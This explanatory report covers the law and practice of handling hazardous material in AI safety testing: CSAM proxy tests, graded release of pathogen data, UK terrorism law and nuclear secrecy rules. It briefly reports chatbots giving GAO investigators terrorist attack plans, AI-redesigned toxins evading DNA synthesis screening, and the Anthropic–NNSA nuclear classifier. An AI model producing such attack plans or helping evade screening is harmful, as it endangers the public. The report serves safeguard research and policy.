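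According to the protocol, there is still no reliable way to detect CSAM in training data or in a model's outputs. Hash matching misses uncatalogued images, so a developer cannot be sure which abuse images a model has learned from. Without a reliable detector for outputs, even an authorised tester would need people to look at the results, which would put their welfare at risk.

The Tech Coalition's guide focuses more on how companies run tests. It recommends that child-safety and legal experts help decide which risks a team can test directly and which need a lawful substitute. Teams may need to repeat tests after a significant change to a model or product, and can add tactics they have seen in real misuse. The guide also suggests that companies disclose changes in their methods between reporting periods, because a better test can make an unchanged model look worse. It says lawful tests still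 provide meaningful information, although legal limits restrict what they can reveal. It does not set a score at which a model counts as safe.

### Does passing a proxy test show that a model is safe?

Passing a proxy test is reassuring only if unsafe models usually fail it. Nobody has published a measurement of how often they fail, and measuring this would require both proxy and direct test results for the same models.

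Suppose that 20 out of 100 models can produce abuse imagery, and that a proxy test passes 72 of the 80 that cannot. If the test catches 18 of the 20 unsafe models, fewer than 3% of the models that pass will be unsafe. If it catches only 10, 12% will be. A developer who knows only that a model passed cannot tell which case applies.

A failed test can also mislead, because almost any capable image model can draw a child in glasses, including one that cannot draw nudity. Creţu and colleagues used the glasses test sensibly, to compare models before and after filtering, but nearly every model would fail if the test were used as a pass mark for a single model. If platforms and developers acted on such results, they would remove many harmless models and weaken others for no clear benefit to children.

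Proxy tests are more convincing when they show that a defence is weak than when they show that it is strong. If a few attempts defeat a filter on a harmless concept, a developer has little reason to trust it with a harmful one. A filter that withstands the test may still fail against offenders, partly because they are unusually persistent. Creţu and colleagues note that some may share computing costs and be willing to wait days for a result, so it is hard to say how many failed attempts would stop them.

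Direct testing would avoid the uncertainty about whether a substitute resembles the real material. Critics can reply that it adds exposure and legal risk for a gain that nobody has measured. This objection is strongest for models that offenders can download and retrain. AISI supports authorised testing but says that checks on base models before release cannot fully prevent misuse. The objection is weaker for a service that runs only on the company's servers, because the tester can examine the same system that an offender would use.

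Another reason the gain has not been measured is that the law bars most of the people who could measure it from running the tests. It would help if the police, or a tester with a future British authorisation, directly tested a small number of models that already have proxy results. They could publish how often the two methods agreed and keep the images secret.

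## How is dangerous biological data graded and released?

Data about a dangerous virus is usually lawful to hold and publish, so a virologist rarely faces the risk of prosecution that CSAM testers do. The harder problem is giving the data to colleagues who would use it well without giving it to everyone else. In 2011 advisers to the United States government recommended such restricted sharing for two influenza papers, but nobody set up a way to do it. In 2026 researchers proposed grading new data about viruses by hazard before release. One non-profit already manages a graded release for a single study.

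### The bird flu papers

In 2011, H5N1 avian influenza was devastating bird populations. It had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin each found mutations that let the virus travel through the air between ferrets, which researchers commonly use to study how influenza might spread between people. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

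American officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the government on research that others could misuse, to review both papers. The board could recommend changes but could not legally require them (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). It advised the journals to publish the main findings and leave out details that would help someone misuse the work. Its chair said the board did not want to keep those details from people with a legitimate need to know, according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*.

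The advice therefore depended on a private channel for the missing details. Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire* reported that the editors of both journals would not decide whether to cut the papers until the government explained how genuine researchers would get the full information. The editors later agreed in principle to the cuts, provided the government created such a channel. In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) convened influenza and public-health experts, who concluded that the idea was impractical, according to Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*.

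In *One Study, Two Paths*, board member Kenneth Berns gave two reasons for the failure. There was no good international system for passing on the details, and no agency was willing to take on the job. The board also noted that many of the unanswered questions were legal. American agencies may have been unwilling partly because they would have had to decide which foreign laboratories and health ministries to trust, including some in countries where the virus was endemic.

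The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider revised versions. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), it voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some further revision. The majority thought the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air between ferrets. They also expected the information to help people monitor influenza in birds and other animals. The minority thought Fouchier's mutated virus did appear to be as pathogenic as the original, and doubted that laboratory mutations would resemble natural ones.

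The board said it changed its position because of new information, whereas Berns stressed that selective sharing had proved unworkable. Both probably mattered. Even the six dissenters agreed on the "critical need" for a way to share sensitive findings with selected people. Without one, the board had to choose between releasing Fouchier's data to everyone and to no one. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's later that year.

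Afterwards the American government focused on reviewing risky experiments before it paid for them. Epstein traces a series of such policies up to 2024, and even the latest applies only to government-funded research. One of them, a 2013 framework for H5N1 experiments, allowed funding only if the results were likely to be broadly shared. A review before funding can stop a dangerous experiment, but it does not create the private channel the board had asked for.

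### Why the new proposal covers only new data

The board worried that a skilled person could follow the H5N1 papers. AI adds another route to misuse, because a model can learn from tables of measurements too large for a person to interpret and could then suggest changes to a virus. For this reason, Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026), in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, asked governments, funders and others to restrict a narrow set of pathogen data. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, detailed the scheme and named its grades Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs). More than 100 researchers had already endorsed data controls at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering.

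The scheme distinguishes sequence data, which records the order of the letters in a virus's genes, from functional data, which records what the virus does, such as how easily a variant infects cells or escapes antibodies. Bloomfield and colleagues are most concerned about functional data that links a virus's genes to its behaviour. They reason that cells and animals are so complex that a model will struggle to predict how a virus behaves from its genes alone.

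Functional data is also easier to control. Sequencing has become so cheap that GenBank, a public archive, holds more than 40 petabytes of genetic sequences. Functional data still requires laboratory experiments and specialist skill, so fewer people can produce it. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, who helped design the scheme, described functional data as a potentially useful choke point in The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*. She also argued that restricting a small amount of data would let academics keep publishing most of their models openly, since much of the field makes progress through open publication.

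The assumption about functional data may be wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness, roughly how well a virus reproduces, from sequences alone. If models can learn enough from large collections of sequences, the most useful training data will be the kind that is already abundant and public. The scheme will then need revision, because it places its strictest controls on the wrong data.

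A lot of hazardous information is already online, including the smallpox genome. Pannu accepts that removing it would take a "Herculean effort" and probably not be worth it, so the rules would apply only to data that scientists have yet to produce. She expects a great deal of new data, because the American government, the OpenAI Foundation and the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub are investing in large biological datasets. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, also favours managing access to the very large datasets produced in the coming years.

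This only partly answers the complaint that the rules would come too late. The rules' value depends on how much more a model could learn from future data than from what anyone can download today. That difference remains largely unmeasured, and Bloomfield and colleagues call for experiments that add and remove particular types of data to measure each one's effect.

### What happened when developers left viruses out

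Two developers have already tried withholding viral data from their own models. One of them, EvolutionaryScale, trained one version of its protein design model, ESM3, with viral data and another without it. The filtered version did noticeably worse on tasks involving viruses. Both versions were tested on the same tasks, so it is fairly clear that the missing data caused the difference.

Evo 2 is a model that reads and generates DNA. Its developers trained it on about 9 trillion DNA base pairs but left out viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi). According to *The time window before biological AI spreads*, the exclusion weakened the model's grasp of human viral sequences and its predictions about human viruses. Pannu, who worked on Evo 2, told The Cognitive Revolution that the model's performance on the excluded viruses was "effectively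 random".

That is a stronger result than a lower score, because a random prediction gives an attacker no useful information. But the Evo 2 team did not train an unfiltered version for comparison, so the model's weakness could be partly because viral genomes are hard to predict. Both sets of tests measured predictions on a computer, so they show that filtering makes a model worse at certain tasks, but not how much this would hinder someone trying to make a virus.

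Later training on the excluded kind of data can partly restore the missing capability. A developer who filters an open model's training data therefore depends on other people not publishing what was removed, which is a strong argument for controlling the data. Developers also have to guess what to leave out. Pannu told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that there is no expert-backed guidance on which data poses a meaningful risk, and that some leading developers voluntarily exclude viral data on their own judgement.

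### The five levels

The levels run from BDL-0, which has no restrictions, to BDL-4. Each depends on what an AI model could plausibly learn from the data.

| Level | What a model could learn | Example of the data | Condition of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below | Genomes of viruses that infect only bacteria | None |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Viral genomes and protein structures | Managed access |
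| BDL-2 | How viruses with the potential to cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive in the environment or avoid detection | Measurements of which species a virus can infect | Accredited identity |
| BDL-3 | What makes viruses that are likely to infect humans spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | Transmission rates for different variants in animals | Approval of the intended use |
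| BDL-4 | What makes a potential pandemic virus worse than its known natural forms | Measurements on variants with enhanced transmissibility, virulence or immune evasion | Pre-screening |

The BDL names resemble the biosafety levels that laboratories use for physical containment, but the two systems are unrelated. An experiment in a biosafety level 2 laboratory could produce data at any BDL.

Each level adds to the security measures of the one below. At BDL-1, the custodian logs who uses the data, limits how much they can download and looks for unusual behaviour, such as a sudden surge in downloads. BDL-2 adds physical security keys for users and hidden watermarks that help officials trace a leaked copy. BDL-3 adds a trusted research environment, which is a secure system for remote execution, like OpenSAFELY. BDL-4 adds facial recognition, among other measures.

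Some of these measures do not work well yet. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that watermarks are hard to preserve when people edit the data, and that hiding sensitive data throughout a research project may be impossible. Researchers mostly use existing trusted research environments to analyse health records. Training a large AI model inside one would take far more computing power, so the custodian might have to build special facilities or work with a large cloud company.

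The custodian would also have to control anything derived from the data, such as trained models. If a researcher published a model trained on BDL-4 data, other people could use its capabilities without seeing the data. Bloomfield and colleagues would therefore stop researchers from exporting the raw weights of models trained on highly hazardous data. A university team could describe such a model in a paper, but other scientists could not download it to check the results.

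#### Two hypothetical datasets

Suppose a botanist sequences the viruses in wild tomato leaves. Nobody expects these viruses to infect people, and the botanist has not measured what they do. The data would still be at BDL-1, because the viruses infect plants, which are eukaryotes. Sequences of viruses that infect soil bacteria would be at BDL-0.

Pannu guessed that about 99% of biological data would stay completely open, and said there were no figures to base this on. That may be right by volume, since most sequence data has nothing to do with viruses. But the tomato example suggests that BDL-1 could affect many scientists who have never thought of their work as a security risk. Pannu described the controls at that level as little more than an account and a check that the user is a legitimate researcher. Even so, a botanist who now posts a file on a public website would have to find a custodian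 for it.

Suppose a virology laboratory makes thousands of variants of a protein from a respiratory virus and records how well human antibodies bind to each one. If the virus belongs to a family that is likely to infect humans, the data is BDL-3, because a model could learn from it how such viruses evade immunity. If the family could cause a human pandemic and some variants evade antibodies better than any known natural strain, the data is BDL-4.

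The laboratory cannot know whether it has produced such variants until it has done the measurements, but under the scheme the lead scientist chooses a level before collecting any data. A cautious scientist would choose BDL-4 and accept the strictest controls, perhaps unnecessarily, while a less cautious one would choose BDL-3 and might find halfway through that the data needed better protection. Classifying the data again once the results are in would solve much of this problem but add paperwork. Pannu expects the top two levels to affect dozens of laboratories or fewer, so the extra work might be manageable.

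All four restricted levels cover only viruses. Under the present definitions, data about anthrax bacteria or a poison such as ricin would remain at BDL-0, however dangerous it was. Pannu's view of the threats helps explain this choice. Anthrax does not spread between people and doctors can treat it with antibiotics, whereas a new pandemic virus could spread around the world before anybody had a vaccine. This is a sensible way to set priorities, but it means that a BDL-0 label would not show that a dataset was harmless.

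### Who would decide

Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The board would write the classification rules and revisit them regularly. A project's lead scientist would apply the rules first, ideally with a simple tool from the board. An institutional or regional committee would then review the decision by a guaranteed deadline. The board or a smaller group of its members would review some of the more concerning types of experiment directly. Scientists could appeal to a separate independent body.

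These details respond to complaints about earlier systems. Committees at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) that control access to human genetic data can take months to consider a request, and scientists have said some of the decisions seem arbitrary. Appealing is difficult or impossible. The NIH also funds much of the research it oversees, which may make it too sympathetic to the scientists involved. The new rules would apply to everybody, whereas the NIH's usually apply only to institutions that take its money and so miss a lot of work in private companies.

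#### Clear rules may advertise the danger

The designers want objective rules so that two committees will classify the same dataset the same way. The board would therefore have to specify viral families, types of data and quantities. But a precise public list of the most dangerous data would also show an attacker what to look for. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard, and a BDL-4 label on a particular dataset would be an even clearer signal. In the H5N1 dispute, the attempt to withhold a few details similarly drew worldwide attention to the two papers.

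Bloomfield and colleagues do not reply to this objection directly. Pannu partly answers it by noting that governments already list transmissibility, virulence and immune evasion as properties of concern in laboratory research. The general categories would therefore reveal very little. The objection is stronger against public labels on individual datasets. A custodian could reduce that risk by showing the catalogue of BDL-3 and BDL-4 data only to accredited users, but scientists who did not know that a dataset existed could not ask to use it.

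#### Small laboratories and poorer countries

Trusted research environments are expensive, especially if they have to support AI training. Bloomfield and colleagues propose that Congress pay a public or private body to build one for small laboratories, and that users' fees help cover the running costs. Pannu told The Cognitive Revolution that universities and research collaborations would probably run these environments better than the government, but that the government should set the standards.

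A subsidised American platform might not help a laboratory in a poorer country. Scientists there might collect the first samples of a new virus, then struggle to get the accredited identity or pay the fees needed to use the resulting data. In 2012 the NSABB worried that if two papers were restricted, other countries would see the United States as withholding information that could protect public health, and that this would damage cooperation against influenza. A scheme that restricted far more papers could cause much wider resentment.

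Remote access could also help poorer laboratories, because a scientist with an ordinary computer could run an analysis on someone else's powerful machines. Whether it helped would depend on who qualified and what access cost. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes criteria for deciding which users are legitimate, but they concern AI tools and would need adapting for data. Bloomfield and colleagues say their scheme will work in the long run only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules. They do not explain how countries without such laboratories would get access.

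Career incentives are another obstacle. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), by a University of Virginia academic who serves on promotion committees, notes that these committees reward papers, open code and open models. It took years to persuade them to value software at all, and most would not treat a restricted release as a meaningful contribution. The argument is about AI tools, but it applies equally to a young virologist deciding whether to spend a year collecting data that few people will be allowed to use.

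### Would controls have slowed the response to COVID-19?

The same academic tested the proposal against the early weeks of the COVID-19 outbreak in *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026). The first genome of the new coronavirus was made public on 10 January 2020. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus's spike protein attached to human cells, and Moderna and BioNTech were using early data to choose vaccine candidates. Studies that linked mutations in that protein to infection or immune evasion would probably have been graded BDL-3 or BDL-4.

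Bloomfield and colleagues want policymakers to lift the restrictions for any pathogen that is causing a significant and continuing outbreak, because sharing data quickly can then save many lives. But in January 2020 nobody knew how serious the COVID-19 outbreak would become. An expert panel would have had to decide whether to lift the restrictions before the need was clear, and the panel might not even have met yet.

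The genome itself would have been less of a problem, because sequence data is at BDL-1. A vaccine designer could have registered in advance and downloaded it immediately. The greater risk would have been to its release. According to Pannu, the Chinese researcher who shared the sequence did not ask the government for permission. A rule requiring scientists to classify such data first might have made that researcher hesitate, or given officials a reason to intervene.

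Pannu also pointed out that vaccine design was quick, while clinical trials, manufacturing and distribution took much longer. This weakens the claim that restricting data would have greatly slowed the response, but a week lost before the design was ready could still have delayed the trials and everything that followed them.

By her account, the vaccine's designers knew that the spike protein was important because other scientists had studied the first SARS virus years earlier. Under the proposed scheme, some of that earlier data might have been restricted when the outbreak began. The exception covers data about the pathogen causing the outbreak, but it is unclear whether it also covers data about close relatives. Researchers could still have learned the general conclusion from published papers, but not necessarily the measurements behind it.

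Vaccine and diagnostic laboratories, including some in countries where new viruses are likely to appear, could be approved in advance to receive the data. They could then start work at the first sign of an outbreak, while the panel decided whether everyone else should have the data too. This would be safer than lifting restrictions automatically, which would be fast but could not be reversed if the outbreak proved minor. The panel would still have to meet within days, because some laboratories that nobody had expected to need the data might not have been approved.

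### A graded release already in operation

DNA synthesis companies make pieces of DNA to order for researchers. Most use software to compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and toxins, and a human expert examines any order it flags. Working entirely on computers, Microsoft researchers found that AI tools could redesign proteins of concern, including the poison ricin, so that the screening software no longer recognised them. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes how the researchers handled the results.

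Following the practice of computer-security researchers, the team worked confidentially for ten months with synthesis companies, biosecurity organisations and others to test and improve the screening systems. They delayed publication until companies had widely adopted the improvements, and the paper appeared in *Science* on 2 October 2025.

Publication was still a problem because the full data and methods could help someone evade screening. Microsoft consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted to release everything so that other scientists could reproduce and extend the work, while others wanted to withhold more. Microsoft chose a graded release managed by the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit.

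IBBIS divides the data and code into several tiers, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the most critical software. A researcher who wants access gives their identity, institution and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts then decides whether the applicant is a legitimate scientist doing relevant research. Before receiving anything, approved users sign an agreement suited to their request, which includes a promise not to disclose the material.

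The arrangement also allows IBBIS to declassify material when the risk falls, and another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment meant to pay for the programme permanently. *Science* accepted the arrangement, and Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed graded access as a way to manage an information hazard.

IBBIS has filled both gaps that Berns identified in 2012, since an international organisation agreed to do the job and has the money to continue. But its case was easier than that of the H5N1 papers. The screening companies had already fixed the flaw as far as they could, whereas nobody could have made people immune to H5N1 before those papers were published. The screening study also had a wealthy sponsor, and public-health officials did not urgently need its data to watch for an outbreak.

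Approved users receive the material itself, so IBBIS relies heavily on their promise not to pass it on. A trusted research environment would give IBBIS more control over copies, but would make the software harder to test with a synthesis company's own systems. Microsoft does not report how many people have applied, how many the committee has refused or how long decisions take. This makes it hard to judge whether the committee is fast enough to be useful or treats unfamiliar institutions fairly.

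Microsoft hopes others will copy the arrangement for sensitive research in chemistry and other fields, and it could also suit restricted virology questions for testing chatbots. Its advantage over the BDL scheme is that a committee can consider any kind of hazard, whereas the BDL definitions would leave data on redesigned ricin unrestricted. But a separate committee and endowment for every hazardous study would be very expensive, so the arrangement suits a few unusual papers better than the regular output of dozens of laboratories.

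### Official action since February 2026

No government appears to have adopted the data levels. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review published in September 2026, still described them as a proposal. The closest official activity has been at the NIH. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that the agency could write the first version of the rules if Congress is slow to act.

The NIH consulted the public from 17 December 2025 to 18 March 2026 on a draft policy for controlled-access data, according to NIH's *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* (2026). FABBS (2026), a federation of behavioural and brain science associations, objected that the draft treated all data the same regardless of privacy risk. The NIH had based the draft on rules against national security threats from access to large sensitive datasets, and FABBS argued that few NIH-funded datasets pose such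 a threat. It asked for tiers based on privacy risk instead. FABBS was concerned with the privacy of research participants, but a tiered system would also be easier to extend to pathogen data than a single set of rules.

Other parts of the government have focused on gathering more data. The Genesis Mission, which the White House announced in late 2025, aims to train AI systems on very large scientific datasets. *Treat Biological Data as a Strategic Resource*, by the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), urges Congress to have the Department of Energy create a single point of entry to high-quality biological data. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC, 2026) warned that federal agencies were already assembling data for the Genesis Mission without coordinated governance. It called for federal infrastructure that would make most data easier to use while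 protecting sensitive data from misuse.

A single point of entry could make the BDL scheme much cheaper, because one secure system could serve many laboratories. The order of work matters, because hazardous data could become easier to find if the government built the entry point before grading the data. The scheme's designers want scientists to classify their data before they collect it. Yassif also supports tiers, but considers it an open question whether they should cover only data on human pathogens or a wider range of biological data.

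## What rules govern terrorist, violent and nuclear material?

Binding law already covers terrorist manuals and nuclear weapons designs, while the rules for grading virus data are still proposals. British law can punish someone just for reading a bomb-making manual online, and American law can treat nuclear weapons information as secret even if a private citizen worked it out alone.

### Information useful to a terrorist

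Section 58 of Britain's *Terrorism Act 2000* makes it an offence to collect, record or possess information "of a kind likely to be useful" to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism. Since 12 April 2019 it has also been an offence to view such information online, even without saving it. The maximum sentence is 15 years in prison. The offence depends on how someone could use the information, so it does not matter whether a terrorist wrote it.

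A chatbot's answer could therefore be a record of the kind section 58 describes. *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) reports that investigators from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, obtained detailed attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. A British team that repeated the exercise and saved the transcripts could be making such records. A plan that would not work might fall outside the offence, but the testers may not know enough to tell whether it would work.

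A person with a "reasonable excuse" has a defence. The 2019 amendment gave examples, which the UK government (2019) described in guidance as clarifying the existing defence. A person has a reasonable excuse if they did not know, and had no reason to believe, that a document contained such information, or if they acted for the purposes of journalism or academic research. Other excuses can also count.

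A university researcher who collects manuals to measure how well a filter detects them fits the research example better than a company's safety tester does, because testing a product is not obviously academic research. The tester could still argue that the excuse is reasonable, and the argument seems strong, but the Act does not guarantee that it will succeed. An auditor who searches a training set for terrorist manuals could not easily claim to have had no reason to expect any, though a developer who had never looked might be able to.

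Section 58 requires the defendant to prove the excuse, but another section of the Act eases this burden. Once the defendant produces enough evidence to raise the defence, the prosecution has to disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. This makes a conviction less likely but does not prevent an arrest.

Sharing the material falls under a different statute, the Terrorism Act 2006, which bans disseminating terrorist publications. Universities UK's *Oversight of security-sensitive research material in UK universities* warns that academic research is not a defence under that Act. The University of Edinburgh describes the offence as disseminating publications in order to encourage terrorism, but being reckless about whether they have that effect is also enough. A tester who sends an extremist test set securely to one colleague probably neither intends to encourage terrorism nor is reckless about doing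 so. Posting the same set on a public website would be much harder to defend, because the tester could not know who would read it. The University of Cambridge's *Guidelines for the storage and handling of security-sensitive research material* advise that distributing material can carry a legal risk even if it is already public.

### The Nottingham arrests

In May 2008 police arrested two men from the University of Nottingham over an al-Qaeda training manual. Rizwaan Sabir, a master's student researching terrorism, had downloaded it from a US government website and emailed it to Hicham Yezza, a friend and university administrator. Staff found the file on Yezza's computer and the university contacted the police, who held both men for almost a week, then released them without any terrorism charge.

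Sabir had a good excuse, but it did not help him until he was already in custody. Universities UK, which represents British universities, published guidance in 2012 that aims to let the police check such an excuse with a phone call. In the current version, from 2019, the system has four parts:

1. The researcher declares the project on an ethics form. This registers research that the university has already approved, and does not review it again.
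2. The university gives the researcher a password-protected folder on a central server. All the sensitive documents go there, including scans of paper ones, and the researcher agrees not to send them to anyone.
3. An ethics officer, usually a senior academic, can see the researcher's name and the titles of the documents, but not their contents.
4. The university tells the local police in advance whom to contact. The officer can then confirm that someone is a declared researcher, and refers longer enquiries to senior management.

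Universities UK recommends treating material as legitimate unless the ethics officer cannot identify it or the researcher responsible for it. Most of the documents in a store of terrorism research material would not be secret, but keeping them on a personal laptop is risky because the collection looks much like one kept by someone planning terrorism.

The system would probably have protected Sabir better than Yezza. An officer could have vouched for a registered student, but Sabir would have broken the rule against sharing by emailing the manual. Yezza was not a researcher on the project, and for people outside research the guidance contains only warnings about what they read and download. According to the guidance itself, once most researchers use a central store, anyone found with undeclared material will look more suspicious.

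Another concern is that the system could stigmatise Muslim researchers. Universities UK replies that registration covers all relevant research, including military projects. That is a fair defence of the registration form, but the warnings to ordinary internet users are mostly about jihadist websites and do not mention far-right ones.

Several universities have adopted similar rules. The University of Essex's *Security-sensitive research materials* follows the national guidance, and Edinburgh strongly advises researchers to get ethics approval before they access any such material. Universities UK does not report how often the police have called an ethics officer or how many arrests this has prevented, so the benefit is plausible but unmeasured.

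#### What an AI team could copy

An AI team that holds extremist test data could register each project before running the first prompt. The entry would not be a legal defence, but a dated record of the project's purpose is much better evidence than an explanation given after an arrest. The team could also name someone outside the project to answer police questions, and introduce them to the police beforehand. Companies do not have an independent ethics committee by default to supply this person, so a senior lawyer might be the closest equivalent.

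Keeping everything in one store would be harder for an AI team than for a historian with 20 manuals, because test software often copies prompts and outputs to logs, backups and bug reports automatically. The team would have to find where this happens and either redirect the copies to the store or turn the copying off. An engineer in London who opened an American colleague's test log in a browser could also be viewing the material under section 58, so the register should list everyone with access, not just the person who ran the test.

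A short description of each test, with the date, the model and the reason for running it, would be more useful to the officer than document titles, which would be of little use for 10,000 numbered outputs. The descriptions would not reveal the contents.

### Footage of attacks

On 15 March 2019 a gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack live on Facebook. Platforms can use hashes to detect copies of this video, but detecting footage of a new attack or an AI-generated imitation requires a classifier trained on examples.

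Section 58 covers photographic and electronic records, so it can apply to a video. Parliament passed Britain's ban on viewing before the Christchurch attack, and it took effect four weeks after the attack. Footage of a shooting may not contain information useful to a terrorist in the way that bomb instructions do. It may show tactics, but its main danger is often that it encourages imitators. If so, the 2006 Act is more relevant, and a researcher who keeps the video faces less legal risk than one who shares it.

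This makes a central archive attractive for violent footage. A custodian could let vetted researchers test their classifiers by remote execution, without passing on any footage. Having fewer copies would also reduce the risk of a leak, which matters to the victims' families as well as the police. The custodian would still need a reasonable excuse of its own for any footage that section 58 covers. A university could probably rely on academic research, but a charity or company would have to make a more general argument.

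Developers can lawfully watch and label a lot of violent footage, which gives them more options than they have with CSAM. They can use news reports, war footage and films with staged shootings as a proxy test. A classifier that works on staged shootings may still fail on shaky helmet-camera footage, but researchers with access to both kinds can measure the difference.

### Nuclear information that belongs to nobody's archive

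American nuclear law covers information as well as documents. The federal rules in eCFR's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) define Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, or the use of that material to produce energy. The only exceptions are data that the government has declassified or moved to another category. The definition does not require the information to come from a government laboratory or a stolen document.

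New information that fits the definition of Restricted Data counts as classified until the Energy Department's director of classification decides otherwise. If someone in the United States generates it privately, without a government contract, the Secretary of Energy or the deputy secretary must decide in writing whether it is Restricted Data, and neither may delegate the decision. The House Committee on Government Operations examined this approach in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), which includes a history of the "born-classified" concept.

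If a tester asks a chatbot about weapons design and gets an answer that is both new and correct, it is unclear how rules written for human authors apply, but a cautious company would assume that the answer might be Restricted Data. The tester probably cannot tell whether it is correct, and the people who can are mostly government specialists with clearances. Much of a chatbot's training data comes from public web pages, which makes its answers less likely to contain secrets. But the rules also allow classification by compilation, which means a collection can be classified even if every item in it is public. This could apply to a well-chosen set of test questions and answers.

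A private developer therefore cannot properly test a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons without the government. In April 2024, Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. NNSA staff red-teamed Claude 3 Sonnet, and later Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a leading AI model in such an environment.

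### Building a filter without sharing the secrets

After a year of these tests, Anthropic and the NNSA began to build a filter for conversations about nuclear weapons. Anthropic announced the filter on 21 August 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). The NNSA could not share its classified knowledge of what makes a question dangerous, and Anthropic could not share its users' private conversations.

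Anthropic describes a workaround in which the NNSA used its red-teaming to write a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, then used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial ones, some concerning and some benign. The NNSA checked the classifier's scores against the correct labels, Anthropic adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the cycle. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 artificial prompts.

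In preliminary testing, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged none of the benign ones. It labelled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly. Since every error was a missed harmful prompt, these figures also reveal the mix of prompts in the test:

share of harmful prompts = (1 − 0.962) ÷ (1 − 0.948) ≈ 0.73

If the test set had just over 300 prompts, only about 80 were benign. A classifier could get all 80 right and still wrongly flag nearly 4% of similar conversations. Real use is also very different from a test set in which almost three-quarters of the prompts are harmful. If 100 out of 100,000 nuclear conversations were harmful, the classifier would catch about 95 of them, but with a false-alarm rate of 4% it would also flag about 4,000 harmless ones.

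Anthropic found false alarms when it applied the classifier to some of Claude's real traffic. During a period of news about nuclear weapons in the Middle East, the classifier flagged some people who were only discussing current events. A second system, which summarises groups of flagged conversations, correctly classed these as harmless. The classifier also flagged Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. This is encouraging, but their prompts were deliberately concerning and probably resembled the test set more than a careful spy's questions would. Anthropic says the classifier performed well on real traffic but gives no detection or false-alarm rate for it.

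#### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic's announcement includes neither the indicators nor the test prompts, so an independent researcher cannot repeat the test. Publishing them would help people word questions to evade the filter. The announcement also omits the NNSA red team's findings, so the public does not know how much dangerous information Claude could provide without the filter.

Even Anthropic's engineers cannot check everything, because the NNSA had to leave out whatever was too secret to share, and that missing information might be what makes a conversation dangerous. The test might not reveal such a gap, because the NNSA supplied both the indicators and the example prompts. The agency could look for gaps by running the classifier on classified prompts in a secure environment and publishing only the score. The public would still have to trust the agency, but the classifier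 would be tested on questions that its builders had never seen.

Anthropic planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar filters with the NNSA. Such partnerships depend on good relations between the government and each company. In early 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over its military use. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reported that the Energy Department was then reviewing all its contracts with the company. It is unclear whether the NNSA has helped to update the filter since then. Anthropic could keep running the existing version without the agency, but it would have no cleared experts to judge whether the indicators still suited newer models.

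### Export controls

Information that is lawful to hold at home may still need a licence before it goes abroad. American export controls can apply to technical data as well as goods, and giving controlled data to a foreign colleague inside the United States can count as an export. In June 2026 the Commerce Department extended these controls to AI models, requiring Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* judged that the most likely legal basis was a 2018 law that lets the department impose such requirements privately where it sees a risk of weapons of mass destruction. Fortune (2026) reported that the department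 relaxed the controls on 30 June and that Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5. Under a similar order, a safety team with members in several countries could suddenly lose access to the model it is testing.

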